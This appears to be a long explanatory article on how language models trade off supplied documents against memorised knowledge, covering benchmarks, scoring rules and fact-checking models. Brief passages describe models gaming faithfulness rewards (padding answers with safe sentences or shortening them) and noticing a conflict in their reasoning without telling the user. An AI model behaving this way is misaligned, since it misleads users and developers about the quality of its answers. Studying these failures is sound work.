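# Training language models to stay faithful to provided documents with synthetic tasks and reinforcement learning

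## What faithfulness to a document means and why models depart from it

A language model's answer is faithful if it is based on the text supplied with the question and agrees with it. This text is called the context, and users often supply documents such as a contract, a patient's record, or a page of search results. Models sometimes give answers that are not based on the context. They write by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another, and they acquire most of their abilities in pretraining, a long first stage of training on an enormous body of text.

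Suppose a passage says "Lyon is the capital of France", and a user asks a model which city the passage gives as the capital. The faithful answer is "Lyon", even though it is false. If the model replies "Paris", its answer is factual, meaning that it agrees with the world, but unfaithful to the passage. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tested real models on nearly the same case in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, pairing the question "What is the capital of France?" with an invented history that pointed to Lyon. A counterfactual context like this, which is altered or written to state something false, can show whether a model answers from the passage or from its own knowledge. With a true passage, the model would reply "Paris" either way. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue in *Faithfulness-QA* that only a contradiction between the two sources separates real use of the context from accidental agreement.

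"Paris" contradicts the passage, but a model can also be unfaithful without contradicting anything. If it replies "Lyon, a city on the Rhône" and the passage never mentions the river, the reply is unfaithful because the context doesn't support the addition, even though it is true. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (Si, Zhao and colleagues) grades a summary or other extended reply as unfaithful if even one statement in it does not follow from the context. Contradictions are easy to catch in a short answer, which is only a few words long and can be matched against a key by a program. Unsupported additions are more of a problem in a long answer, which is written in full sentences and has no such key.

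### When the document should decide the answer

A lawyer who asks about the notice period in a contract wants the period stated in that contract, however unusual it is. A doctor wants the dose in the patient's record, even if it differs from the standard dose. A summary is useful only as far as it reflects its source, and Si and colleagues cite summarizing legal documents as a task that leaves no room for distortion. Faithfulness also matters when information has changed since pretraining. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that calls a library function the way it appeared in pretraining, although a newer version of the library may have changed the interface. If the new manual is in the context, the agent should follow it.

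Sometimes a model should not follow the document. A schoolchild who asks for the capital of France and happens to paste in the Lyon passage needs the answer "Paris", or at least a warning that the passage is wrong. Sun, Bai and Dredze object in *Task Matters* that earlier analyses mostly assumed a task in which the model should always follow the passage. Their objection seems right, and it limits what training for faithfulness can achieve, because a model that follows every document will also repeat any falsehood planted in one. How a model should treat an unreliable document is a separate design problem.

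### Memory, conflict and the ways of training

The model's other source is its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training and can recall without a document. The name refers to the model's parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. A knowledge conflict arises when the context and the parametric knowledge give different answers. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, by Xu, Qi and colleagues, also applies the term to passages that disagree with one another and to memory that is inconsistent with itself, but the Lyon case is a conflict between context and memory. These conflicts matter in practice because of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system fetches passages to help the model answer, and fetching them serves no purpose if the model then answers from memory.

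Developers change a model's behaviour after pretraining by training it further. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate given answers. Given the Lyon passage and the question, it is trained to make the target answer "Lyon" more probable. Instruction tuning, which turns a raw "base" model into an assistant, relies heavily on SFT over a broad mix of requests. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers, one marked better than the other, and raises the probability of "Lyon" relative to "Paris". In reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward, the model samples its own answers and a fixed rule scores them, for instance 1 for "Lyon" and 0 for anything else. The update then favours the answers that scored well, so nobody has to write a model answer. But as Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found with small models in a puzzle world, this kind of training can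 only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces occasionally. CANOE, the method of Si and colleagues, applies reinforcement learning to 10,000 synthetic questions. With it, a model of 8 billion parameters had a higher average score on their tests than the much larger GPT-4o.

### Why reliance on the document rises and then falls

Pretraining does not favour the context over what the model has stored in its weights. The training loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction, treats every token the same whether it came from the context or the weights, and Ju and colleagues see this as the root cause of unfaithfulness. One would expect instruction tuning to correct this, since many instructions come with a text to work on.

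Goyal and colleagues tested that expectation. They tuned three open models (Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B) on three common instruction sets (TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca). Every 50 steps, they measured how often the model gave the context's answer when it conflicted with what the model had already learned. Their tests included a set of 400 questions on passages about invented world events and a set of biographies of 500 real people in which a program had swapped names and achievements. A third set used no documents and asked the model to end a famous quotation with the wrong word, such as "heavy" after "Absence makes the heart grow".

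Reliance on the context rose at first and then fell. For Llama2-7B on TULU, it rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to about 35%. On the invented world events alone, it rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. Meanwhile, scores on standard benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension kept improving, so a developer who watched only those scores would have missed the decline. Goyal and colleagues named this pattern context-parametric inversion.

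They ruled out several simple explanations. The decline remained after they removed the 5% of Alpaca examples that mention countries or capitals, which might have taught the model facts that contradicted the test passages. It also remained when they trained only on the examples that came with a context, about 30% of Alpaca, so a shortage of such examples was not the cause. Explicitly instructing the model to answer only from the input context did not prevent the decline either. It was not ordinary overfitting, because the peak came well before the end of the first pass through the data.

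Whether an example needed its context did matter. "Emmy loved playing violin in free time. What instrument did Emmy play?" is context-critical because nobody could answer the question without the passage. If Einstein replaces Emmy, the example is no longer context-critical, because the model can answer from memory. Goyal and colleagues removed the quarter of the Alpaca examples whose answers the model could best predict without the context. Reliance on the context then barely declined, though the filter also somewhat reduced benchmark performance. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set, the same filter eliminated the decline.

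They also derived the pattern in a one-layer transformer, a minimal version of the network behind current language models. Its input consists of a context token *c*, a subject *s* and a relation *r*, for example Lyon, France and capital. The scores for the possible answers are

z = σ_c·v(c) + σ_s·v(s) + σ_r·v(r),

where v(x) is the list of scores that token x contributes and the weights σ, which sum to 1, are the attention on each token. In the Lyon case v(c) favours "Lyon" and v(s) favours "Paris", so the balance of σ_c and σ_s settles the answer. The two start out equal. During tuning, context-critical examples push σ_c up, because in them only the context predicts the target. An example such as Paris, France, capital pushes the other way: the subject already predicts "Paris" more strongly than the context token does, and more attention to the subject reduces the error further. At first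 the context-critical examples have the larger errors and dominate the update. Once the model has learned them, little error is left there and the opposite push takes over. Goyal and colleagues prove that, for a suitable learning rate and at least as many context-critical examples as redundant ones, the share of probability on the context's answer rises after one update and is lower again after two.

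The proof covers two steps of a toy network, so it shows only that the mechanism can produce the curve. The filtering experiment is better evidence that a similar mechanism operates in full-size models.

The same work suggests that training on counterfactual passages is an unreliable fix. Goyal and colleagues added such passages to Alpaca, equal to 10% of its size. Reliance on the context improved for the biographies, which resemble the added data, but not for the quotations. Accuracy on SQuAD, where the passages are true, dropped from 76% to 62%.

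*On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) also reports that tuned models become worse at extracting information from a user's text when the prompt uses the chat template, the fixed format that marks the turns of a conversation. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025) attributes part of this loss to tuning on question-and-answer pairs without a document, which encourages models to answer from memory. It proposes placing the relevant document before the target answer during training.

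### When models accept a contrary document

How strongly a model resists a false passage also depends on how the passage is written. Earlier researchers made false passages by swapping names, and concluded that models are stubborn. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the models resisted because swapping names had made the passages incoherent. For example, a passage might name London as the capital of the USA and then mention the Washington Monument.

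Xie and colleagues first had each of eight models answer a question from memory and write out the supporting background. ChatGPT then wrote a fluent passage supporting a different answer. A separate model confirmed that each passage supported its answer, and Xie and colleagues dropped cases in which a model changed its answer when given its own background text as evidence. The models chose between the memory answer, the contrary answer and "uncertain". Xie and colleagues measured the memorization ratio, f_m / (f_m + f_c), where f_m is the number of memory answers and f_c the number of contrary ones.

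The models mostly answered from memory when given word-swapped passages. But when they were given only fluent evidence against their memory, ChatGPT gave the memory answer in 3.7% of the decided cases on PopQA, a set of questions about named entities, and GPT-4 did so in 8.9%. With one passage supporting memory and one contradicting it, these ratios rose to 43.0% and 65.4%. GPT-4 still gave the memory answer about half the time when two passages contradicted it and one supported it. For the most popular subjects, GPT-4's ratio with evidence on both sides reached 80%, presumably because those facts appeared most often in its pretraining data.

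These results seem to conflict with the decline that Goyal and colleagues measured, which also appeared on fluent passages. Goyal and colleagues suggest one reason is that most of Xie and colleagues' passages were easy because the answer came near the beginning, while its position varied in their own passages. The two studies also used different models and answer formats.

### What later work adds

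Both sets of experiments used models that are now old. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions in three newer families, at 3 to 4 billion parameters. When the false claim was a single bare sentence, the base models followed it in 65–87% of cases and the tuned models in 22–37%. When a coherent passage made the same claim, every model followed it in at least 88% of cases. Tuning made the models resist bare assertions, but they remained nearly as likely to follow a well-written falsehood. The paper also traced the choice of whether to follow the claim to a few attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Mostly the same heads mattered before and after tuning, though their strengths differed. Instruction tuning therefore preserves the model's mechanism for using the context,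 and further training may only need to strengthen it.

In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), base models were generally at least as open to contrary context as tuned ones. Qwen3-8B was an exception, as its tuned version agreed with the context 18.1% more than its base version did.

Larger recent models hardly resist a false statement in the simplest case. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, placed one false sentence before a question, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. Under Pandere and colleagues' account, the models should have resisted a bare sentence. Model size may explain the difference, though neither design isolates it. When the model had already given its own answer earlier in the conversation, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%, and they fell further for well-known subjects. The wording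 of the prompt had a larger effect than either of these factors. When told to use their own knowledge, the five models in the experiment followed the sentence in only 6–71% of cases.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models resist the context more when a fact is changeable, and that a fact's changeability predicts this resistance better than its popularity does. Users most need the document for these facts, because it may describe a recent change. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when measuring changeability by the number of edits to database entries, but the questions there concerned stable matters such as who directed a film.

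The bare Lyon question is often too easy a test for the newest models. They are more likely to fail when passages compete, when the conversation contains earlier commitments, or when a long answer leaves room for unsupported additions. To train for faithfulness, a developer first has to define the behaviour, including the requests for which the document should not decide the answer. The developer then measures how far the model departs from that behaviour, builds tasks with known correct answers, and rewards answers that match the document. Finally, the developer checks that a higher reward reflects better use of the document rather than a shortcut.

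## Testing which source a model follows when document and memory disagree

Developers usually measure faithfulness by giving a model a counterfactual passage and recording whether its reply matches the passage or its memory. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) sets out the procedure that many later tests adapt.

### How a conflict test works

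One of their questions is whom the United States fought in World War I. The tester first asks the model without a document, to check that it has an answer for a document to contradict, and the model replies "Germany". The tester then takes a passage reporting that the United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917, replaces every "Germany" with "Taiwan", and gives the model the altered passage with the same question. The tester counts "Taiwan" as the document's answer, "Germany" as the memorized one, and anything else, such as "Japan" or a refusal, as neither.

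Longpre and colleagues instead began by keeping only the questions that the model answered correctly when given the unaltered passage. This shows that the model can find an answer in such a passage, but not that it remembers the answer, since it could have read "Germany" in the passage. Xie and colleagues first asked the questions without a document. A careful tester does both, because a model that fails on the true passage has a reading problem, so its failure on the altered one is weak evidence of how it handles conflict between document and memory.

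Longpre and colleagues use the memorization ratio, which Xie and colleagues later adopted. It is the number of original answers divided by the total number of original and substituted answers. Suppose that out of 100 questions a model gives the substituted answer to 55, the original answer to 30 and some other answer to 15. The ratio is 30/(30 + 55), or 35%. Accuracy, the share of all questions on which the model gave the document's answer, is 55%.

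The ratio can mislead because it leaves out the 15 other replies. A second model that gives 11 substituted answers, 6 original ones and 83 others has a ratio of 6/17, which is also 35%, but its accuracy is only 11%. Longpre and colleagues found a similar problem with a model that could only copy a stretch of text from the passage. Its ratio was close to zero, as expected, since the altered passage no longer contained the original answer. But on at least 15% of the questions it had answered correctly before the swap, it copied text that was neither the original answer nor the substituted one. On a set of news questions, it did so 27% of the time.

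A ratio can also be low because the model never knew the original answer. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) notes that this may be true of some questions with the lowest ratios. A model with no knowledge of World War I would answer "Taiwan" and appear perfectly faithful. Asking the question without a document therefore matters, because it shows whether the model knows the original answer.

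The ratio also varies with the model's size, its training and the form of the test. Longpre and colleagues trained versions of T5, an early Google language model, to answer questions from a single retrieved passage. On questions similar to the training data, the ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest version (60 million parameters) to at least 50% for the largest (11 billion). *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) measured less than 3.6% on the same collection of questions for a model trained with many passages per question.

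### Swapping names in Natural Questions

That collection is Natural Questions, which pairs Google users' questions with Wikipedia passages. Longpre and colleagues wrote a program that selects questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organization or location. It then draws another answer of the same type from the collection and substitutes it for the original throughout the passage. The method takes little effort, and because the program makes each substitution, it also supplies the correct answer to each altered item. Si and colleagues use 2,773 such items to test CANOE.

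Human graders looked at 80 to 100 of the altered passages and judged the replacement grammatical in 84% of cases, compared with 98% for the original passages. When the graders marked the words that answered the question, they chose the expected answer in 82% of the altered passages and 91% of the originals. A model can therefore lose points on items where a human reader would also have missed the expected answer.

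Some replacements are absurd. One passage describes the 251-kilometre-long "His Airness River", and another gives "Chile" as the meaning of the Spanish phrase "El Pollo Loco". Ju and colleagues applied the same idea to almost 100,000 questions. In one passage, their program replaced every "Chicago" with "Amritsar", which left an actor born in "Amritsar, Illinois". The leftover state name makes the passage incoherent, and Xie and colleagues suspected that this kind of incoherence makes models resist swapped names. If the model then answers "Chicago", the tester can't tell whether it ignored the passage or used other clues in it.

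Name-swapping also limits what a test can cover. Ju and colleagues' program discarded 43% of its source questions, most often because it could not match the answer to a named entity. This excludes questions answered with yes, no, or a descriptive phrase, so a good score on swapped names doesn't show how the model would handle a clause that changes a condition or a method.

### ConFiQA and questions that take several steps

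*Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training method of that name and a larger test, ConFiQA, which has three parts of 6,000 items each. The facts come from Wikidata, a public database that stores them as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Bobby Moore, country of citizenship, United Kingdom). Bi and colleagues chose subjects from heavily visited Wikipedia pages so that models would remember the facts well. GPT-4 wrote a true description of each subject, and a program then replaced the object in it, along with the object's aliases and grammatical variants.

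In the first part, QA, each question depends on one altered fact. Questions in the second part, multi-hop reasoning (MR), require a chain of two to four facts, one of them altered. In the third part, multi-conflicts (MC), every fact in the chain is false. One MC question asks for the head of state of the country where Bobby Moore, an English footballer, holds citizenship. In the passage, Moore is American and Željko Komšić, a Bosnian politician, leads the United States. The faithful answer is "Željko Komšić" and the memorized one is "Charles III". A model that accepts the first change but not the second would name the actual American president. That answer mixes the two sources, so it doesn't fit neatly into either category, document or memory.

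Longer chains also test reasoning. When Si and colleagues ran 500 items from each part, the share of GPT-4o's replies that contained the document's answer fell from 52.2% on QA to 30.3% on MC. Some of this drop may come from difficulty linking the facts rather than resistance to them. As a control, Si and colleagues ran the same questions with true passages. Across all three parts, GPT-4o's replies contained the expected answer 79.6% of the time with true passages and 42.7% with altered ones. So GPT-4o missed about 20% of the questions even without a conflict, and the conflict lowered its score by another 37 percentage points.

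Because ConFiQA's passages began as true descriptions, their false fragments sit among accurate statements about the same subject. Bi and colleagues meant this to imitate noisy search results, but an accurate detail can contradict the altered one, as with "Amritsar, Illinois." They acknowledge that they have not extensively tested their approach in ordinary retrieval systems. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) reuses ConFiQA items in PFaithBench, which pairs each passage with a version that lacks the answer.

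### FaithEval and the fall of GPT-4o

Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024), in *FaithEval*, avoided such leftovers by having a model write the false passages from scratch. Their counterfactual test has about 1,000 items based on ARC-Challenge, a set of school-level multiple-choice science questions. For each question, they picked a wrong option at random and had GPT-4o write several paragraphs of invented evidence for it. A second model checked that the passage supported only that option. One item asks why a tree branch floats on water, and its passage attributes floating to the magnetism of wood, citing centuries of scientific observation and the practices of early Scandinavian shipbuilders.

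Without a passage, GPT-4o chose the true answer 96.3% of the time. With the false passage, it gave the passage's answer only 47.5% of the time. The second figure counts the passage's false answer as correct, so the difference between the two does not measure a loss of ability. People found the passage's answer in 95% of the passages they checked, so the passages were not especially hard to read.

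The ranking of the 18 models changed sharply when they were given a passage. GPT-4o fell from first to 17th, while Mistral-7B, a small open model, rose from last to third. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, was third without a passage and second with one, so models that knew more did not always resist the passage more. Ming and colleagues tested models released up to September 2024, so these results are dated. In 2025, Si and colleagues reported somewhat higher scores for models that reason at length before answering, with 52.0% for OpenAI's o1 and 60.1% for DeepSeek R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 45.6% in its ordinary mode and 57.0% when it reasoned first.

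FaithEval's format affects these figures. The options include both the true answer and the false one, which probably makes the true answer easier to choose than in an open question. Guessing alone would score between 20% and 33%, depending on the number of options. Only 68.9% of the passages contain the expected answer word for word, and in the rest the model has to work out which option the passage supports. Ming and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 68.9% alone and still found a large gap for most models.

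### How scoring changes the verdict

Each of these tests needs a rule for deciding whether a reply gives the document's answer. Exact match (EM) awards 1 if the whole reply equals the key, usually after the program strips capitals and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. Containment scoring, which many papers simply call accuracy, awards 1 if the key appears anywhere in the reply. Bi and colleagues use a stricter form of containment that rejects a reply if it also includes the original answer or negates the document's answer. The rules disagree on quite ordinary replies to the Taiwan passage:

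| Reply | Exact match | Containment | Strict containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| According to the passage, the United States fought Taiwan. | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The passage names Taiwan, but the United States actually fought Germany. | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| It was Germany, not Taiwan. | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Exact match marks the second reply wrong only because it is a sentence, which happens constantly with chat models. On the QA part of ConFiQA, Llama-2-7B gave the document's answer in 61.5% of its replies by the strict rule, but its exact-match score was 0.5%. Exact match also marks down much terser models. Some of the "other" replies that Longpre and colleagues inspected by hand were shortened forms of a listed answer, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam".

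Plain containment has the opposite fault, because it passes the last reply in the table even though that reply rejects the document. When Bi and colleagues applied plain containment to Llama-3-8B's replies on name-swapped Natural Questions, 60.7% contained the substituted answer and 69.5% contained the original, so at least 30% contained both. The memorization ratio computed from these counts is 53.4%, slightly in favor of memory, but it counts each reply containing both answers once for each side.

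Longer replies also have more chances to contain the document's answer. CANOE trains a model to write a long answer followed by a short one. On ConFiQA, Si and colleagues found the document's answer in 80.9% of the short answers from their Llama-based model and in 92.3% of its long ones. They take this as evidence that the long answers are correct. It could equally mean that some long answers mention the document's answer in passing, since string matching counts those mentions too.

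The choice of scoring rule can reverse a comparison. In the same experiments, Qwen2.5-32B scored higher than the smaller Qwen2.5-7B on ConFiQA by containment (66.4% against 61.0%) but lower by exact match (44.5% against 52.5%). The choice can also inflate the measured effect of training. On the version of ConFiQA with true passages, CANOE raised Llama-3-8B's exact-match score by 71.3 points, from 11.4% to 82.7%, but its containment score by only 25.6 points. Much of the larger gain came from the model learning to reply in a few words, which is useful for a program that reads the output but is not the same as relying on the document.

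Strict containment looks like the best of the three for a conflict test, but it marks the third reply in the table as a failure, even though that reply reports the document accurately and warns the user that the document is wrong. Many users would prefer that reply to a bare "Taiwan". A developer who wants such warnings needs a separate category for them. Replies of several sentences require a checker instead, which is a model that judges whether a passage supports a sentence.

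### How the prompt shifts the scores

Rewording the prompt can also change the result. *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (2023) proposed opinion-based prompts, which present the passage as someone's statement and ask for the answer in that person's opinion. The question is then about what someone claimed, so the model's own knowledge matters less. Bi and colleagues combined this wording with an explicit instruction and tested it on the QA part of ConFiQA. The share of faithful replies rose from 24.0% to 58.0% for Qwen2-7B and from 61.5% to 77.3% for Llama-2-7B. Llama-2-7B's exact-match score rose from 0.5% to 54.7%, so the prompt had also shortened its replies.

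The prompt's effect on Llama-3-8B depends on the measure. The share of faithful replies fell slightly, from 35.8% to 32.7%, but the share of memorized answers fell further, from 44.3% to 30.3%, so the memorization ratio improved from 55.3% to 48.2%. Replies that were neither faithful nor memorized rose from about 20% to 37%. On name-swapped Natural Questions, the same prompt raised the model's share of replies containing the document's answer from 60.7% to 87.4%.

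Differences of this kind make scores from separate papers hard to compare. Bi and colleagues report that GPT-4o gave the document's answer on 12.1% of the QA items in ConFiQA, whereas Si and colleagues report 52.2%. For Llama-3-8B, their exact-match scores are 0.0% and 60.0%, respectively. Si and colleagues used a different prompt, a smaller sample and a more lenient test of whether the response contained the answer, and no experiment has measured the effect of each difference separately. A developer can trust a comparison within one study, where every model faces the same conditions, but not one between a new model's score and a score from another paper.

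### Faithfulness or willingness to play along

FaithEval's prompt instructs the model to answer "using only the information provided in the context". A model that explains the floating branch by buoyancy has not followed that instruction, so the test does measure faithfulness in that sense. But the model may have correctly extracted the passage's claim about magnetism and still not repeated it, since the question is why a branch floats, not what reason the passage gives. A high score is also ambiguous, because a model can earn it by reading carefully or by agreeing with whatever is in the prompt.

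Longpre and colleagues recognized this problem in 2021. They deliberately made some nonsensical swaps, such as replacing a date with the name of an organization. Their T5 model still gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions close to its training data. They noted that a passage like this may deserve distrust, and suggested that keeping the original answer could give some protection against planted misinformation.

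Results on current models show that whether a model follows a document depends heavily on how plausible the document is. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) compared GPT-5.4, a Claude model, a Gemini model and open-weight models on several sets of conflicting evidence. The models accepted FaithEval's evidence least often. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept their memorized answers most often, while Gemini behaved more like the open-weight models. On their own, these results would suggest that the gap of 2024 persists in some of the strongest systems, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 almost always followed the single false sentence in the experiment by Jeripity Venkata. The two studies used different passages, questions and instructions, so neither result establishes a general tendency to follow or resist documents.

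In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, a set of claims from psychology misled the models most easily. The models also pointed out the conflict least often with these claims, presumably because the claims were plausible. Jeripity Venkata cites a related result from Sun and colleagues. On tasks where GPT-5.2 was supposed to answer from its own knowledge, its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt included a highly plausible contrary passage. A model can therefore reject an implausible claim, such as the magnetic branch, and still accept a believable falsehood.

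A model may also notice a conflict without telling the user. Gemini and two open-weight models mentioned the conflict substantially more often in their reasoning than in the justification they gave the user, while Claude mentioned it more often in the justification. All the models were more likely to keep the memorized answer when they mentioned the conflict, but Gemini and the Qwen models sometimes mentioned it and adopted the document's answer anyway. A tester who records only the final answer would confuse these cases with uncritical agreement.

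In a working retrieval system, name-swapped passages can also make a model decline to answer. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, an older model, on a collection containing original and altered versions of the same documents. Under the basic search method, an altered passage reached the model for 85% of the affected questions, but only 3.5% of its answers contained the substituted value. With a different method of ranking the passages, the share of questions it declined to answer rose from 32.0% to 42.5%. Because the original answer was also in the collection, a reply that gave it was not evidence of memory. The harm appeared mainly as abstentions, which the memorization ratio does not count.

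In medicine, it is debatable whether a high score for following the document is desirable. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues built a set of clinical questions that require a model to compare treatments using counterfactual trial evidence. They ask what should happen when the supplied evidence conflicts with what the model has learned or with its safety rules. Anyone who rewards only the document's answer is assuming that the model should follow the document in these cases.

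Testers can check whether a model can report a passage's claim without accepting it by asking two questions. If the passage says a branch floats because of magnetism, the model should answer "magnetism" to "According to the passage, why does the branch float?" and "buoyancy" to "The passage may contain errors. Why does a branch actually float?" A model that answers both correctly has read the passage and kept its own knowledge. A model that answers "magnetism" both times follows the document regardless of the request. One that answers "buoyancy" both times fails the test of faithfulness, even though the first question clearly asks what the passage says. Current models will probably differ on the second question, as they did in Jeripity Venkata's experiment when told to rely on their own knowledge.

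## Scoring long answers against the document

Suppose a lease requires the tenant to give two months' notice and pay a deposit of 900 euros, and a user asks a model to summarize the tenant's duties. Many summaries would be faithful, so a tester can't write one answer key that matches them all. A program could search each reply for "two months", as in containment scoring, but it would also pass a reply that says "The tenant must give two months' notice and gets the deposit back within 30 days." The lease never mentions 30 days. To catch such additions, the tester has to compare every statement in the reply with the document.

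### Checking each sentence

Testers usually automate the comparison. A program splits the answer into sentences, and a checker judges only whether the document supports each one, not whether it is true. The program then combines the verdicts into a score.

A single sentence may contain several claims. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) discusses an interview about airline delays and a one-sentence summary of it. According to the summary, some airlines argue that weather and labor problems are beyond their control, but experts disagree. In the interview, the airlines' critic accepts their excuse about weather and rejects only the one about labor. So the summary is partly wrong, and a checker can discover this only by connecting remarks from different parts of the interview.

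Some testers break each sentence into single facts before checking it. Tang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from this. GPT-4's accuracy as a checker rose by 0.3 points and their own best model's fell by 1.4, while the cost rose two- to fourfold. But splitting does show the tester which fact in a sentence failed.

Sentences taken out of an answer can also be hard to interpret. For example, "It is due in advance" is hard to check without the previous sentence to show what "it" refers to. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite such sentences to stand alone, but accuracy did not improve, perhaps because the document usually made the reference clear. They still expect rewriting to matter as answers become more complex.

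### MiniCheck, AlignScore and large judges

MiniCheck is a family of small language models, the best of which has 770 million parameters. Each model reads a document and a sentence and outputs a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as support. Most checkers return scores near 0 or 1, so changing the threshold slightly has little effect. With several documents, MiniCheck checks the sentence against each one and accepts it if any of them supports it. It can therefore reject a sentence that only two documents together support, unless the tester joins the documents.

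To train it, Tang and colleagues needed many subtle errors with reliable labels. Labelling real errors by hand is slow, so they constructed artificial ones. They split a human-written claim into single facts and had GPT-4 write, for each fact, two sentences that support it only in combination. For the fact that a bridge is older than a tunnel, one sentence might date the bridge to 1932 and the other date the tunnel to 1950. GPT-4 then wrote a document that contained all of these sentences and so supported the claim. It also wrote a version without one of the sentences, such as the one dating the tunnel. This version was almost the same but no longer supported the claim. Training on such pairs teaches the model to check every fact and to combine evidence from different sentences.

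These invented documents were rather artificial, so the researchers also started from real ones. They had GPT-4 summarize a portion of each document in one sentence, deleted the portion's sentences one at a time, and recorded which facts in the summary still followed from the remaining text. The two methods gave about 14,000 examples, to which they added 21,000 from an existing collection. Since GPT-4 helped decide the labels, MiniCheck may have inherited some of its mistakes.

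AlignScore, an earlier checker, also gives each sentence a support score. It has 355 million parameters and was trained on 4.7 million examples, over a hundred times as many as MiniCheck. When Tang and colleagues trained AlignScore further on their 14,000 synthetic examples, its accuracy rose from 70.4% to 72.7%, so the kind of training example evidently matters more than the number.

A tester can also prompt a large general-purpose model to act as the judge. Tang and colleagues compared all these options on LLM-AggreFact, which combines ten collections of sentences that people had labelled as supported or unsupported. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages how often the checker accepts supported sentences and how often it rejects unsupported ones, so a checker that accepts everything scores 50%.

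| Checker | Parameters | Balanced accuracy | Cost of the 13,000-item test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 355 million | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck (best version) | 770 million | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | undisclosed | 74.1% | $165 |
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | 75.3% | $107 |

These large models date from 2023 and 2024, but small checkers remain popular because they cost less. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, checking an answer with GPT-4 can easily cost ten times as much as producing it. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke-MiniCheck*, a later small model, scored 77.4% on the same benchmark and returns a result in about 200 milliseconds.

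### Combining the verdicts

Let s be 1 for a sentence that the document supports and 0 for one that it does not. For an answer of n sentences, the two common scores are

share supported = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

all-or-nothing = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ.

An answer with one unsupported sentence out of five scores 80% if the score is the share of supported sentences, and 0 if every sentence must be supported. If each of the five sentences has an independent 95% chance of being supported, the expected share is 95%, but the answer passes the all-or-nothing test only 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the time. A ten-sentence answer passes 60% of the time.

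Errors are rarely independent, because a model that misreads a clause may build several sentences on the misreading. If 95% of sentences are faithful, the pass rate for five-sentence answers could be as high as 95%, if the errors fill whole answers, or as low as 75%, if no answer contains more than one. Models that score 95% in one paper and 77% in another may therefore be equally faithful.

Si and colleagues use the all-or-nothing rule for CANOE's long answers. Their measure, FaithScore, is the percentage of responses in which MiniCheck finds no unsupported statement. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) instead defines faithfulness as the share of supported sentences, which developers also commonly use as a training reward.

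A model could exploit either rule. Under all-or-nothing scoring, each additional sentence is another chance to fail, so short answers have an advantage. Under the share rule, a model can raise its score by adding safe sentences. Adding five to the answer with one bad sentence raises its score from 80% to 90% without fixing the error. The all-or-nothing rule seems closer to what the user of a legal summary needs, because one invented clause could do real harm. The share is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a model makes one mistake per answer or four.

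### How often checkers agree with people

A checker with an average balanced accuracy of 75% still makes many mistakes, and its accuracy can vary widely with the kind of text. On REVEAL, one of the ten collections in LLM-AggreFact, MiniCheck reached 86.2% and GPT-4 87.8%. On ExpertQA, which contains answers to questions written by experts, they reached 59.0% and 59.2%, not far above the 50% that a checker would score by accepting everything. Either would probably be of little use to a developer whose documents resemble those in ExpertQA.

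RAGTruth is a collection of model responses in which human annotators marked any text that the source does not support. The responses include summaries, answers to questions, and texts written from structured data. In *HARPO*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had several large models judge whether each response contained unsupported text, then compared their judgments with the annotators'. They report recall, the share of faulty responses that the judge flagged, and precision, the share of flagged responses that the annotators also found faulty.

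GPT-4o had a recall of 93% but a precision of 56%, so the annotators had found nothing wrong in almost half the responses it flagged. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a recall of 99% and a precision of 45%, or 27% on the question-answering part alone. Among the Qwen3 models, precision dropped from about 60% at 8 billion parameters to about 50% in both versions with 235 billion, while recall rose from 90% to 98%. The large models may apply a stricter standard than the annotators did, or they may have noticed errors that the annotators overlooked, but it's impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

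Yu and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter judge on RAGTruth's own training examples. Its precision rose to 86%, but it caught only 72% of the faulty responses. Which judge is better for a developer depends on the task. A judge that screens medical summaries before a doctor reads them should miss as few faulty ones as possible, even if it raises more false alarms. For comparing two models, the judge's errors need to affect both about equally.

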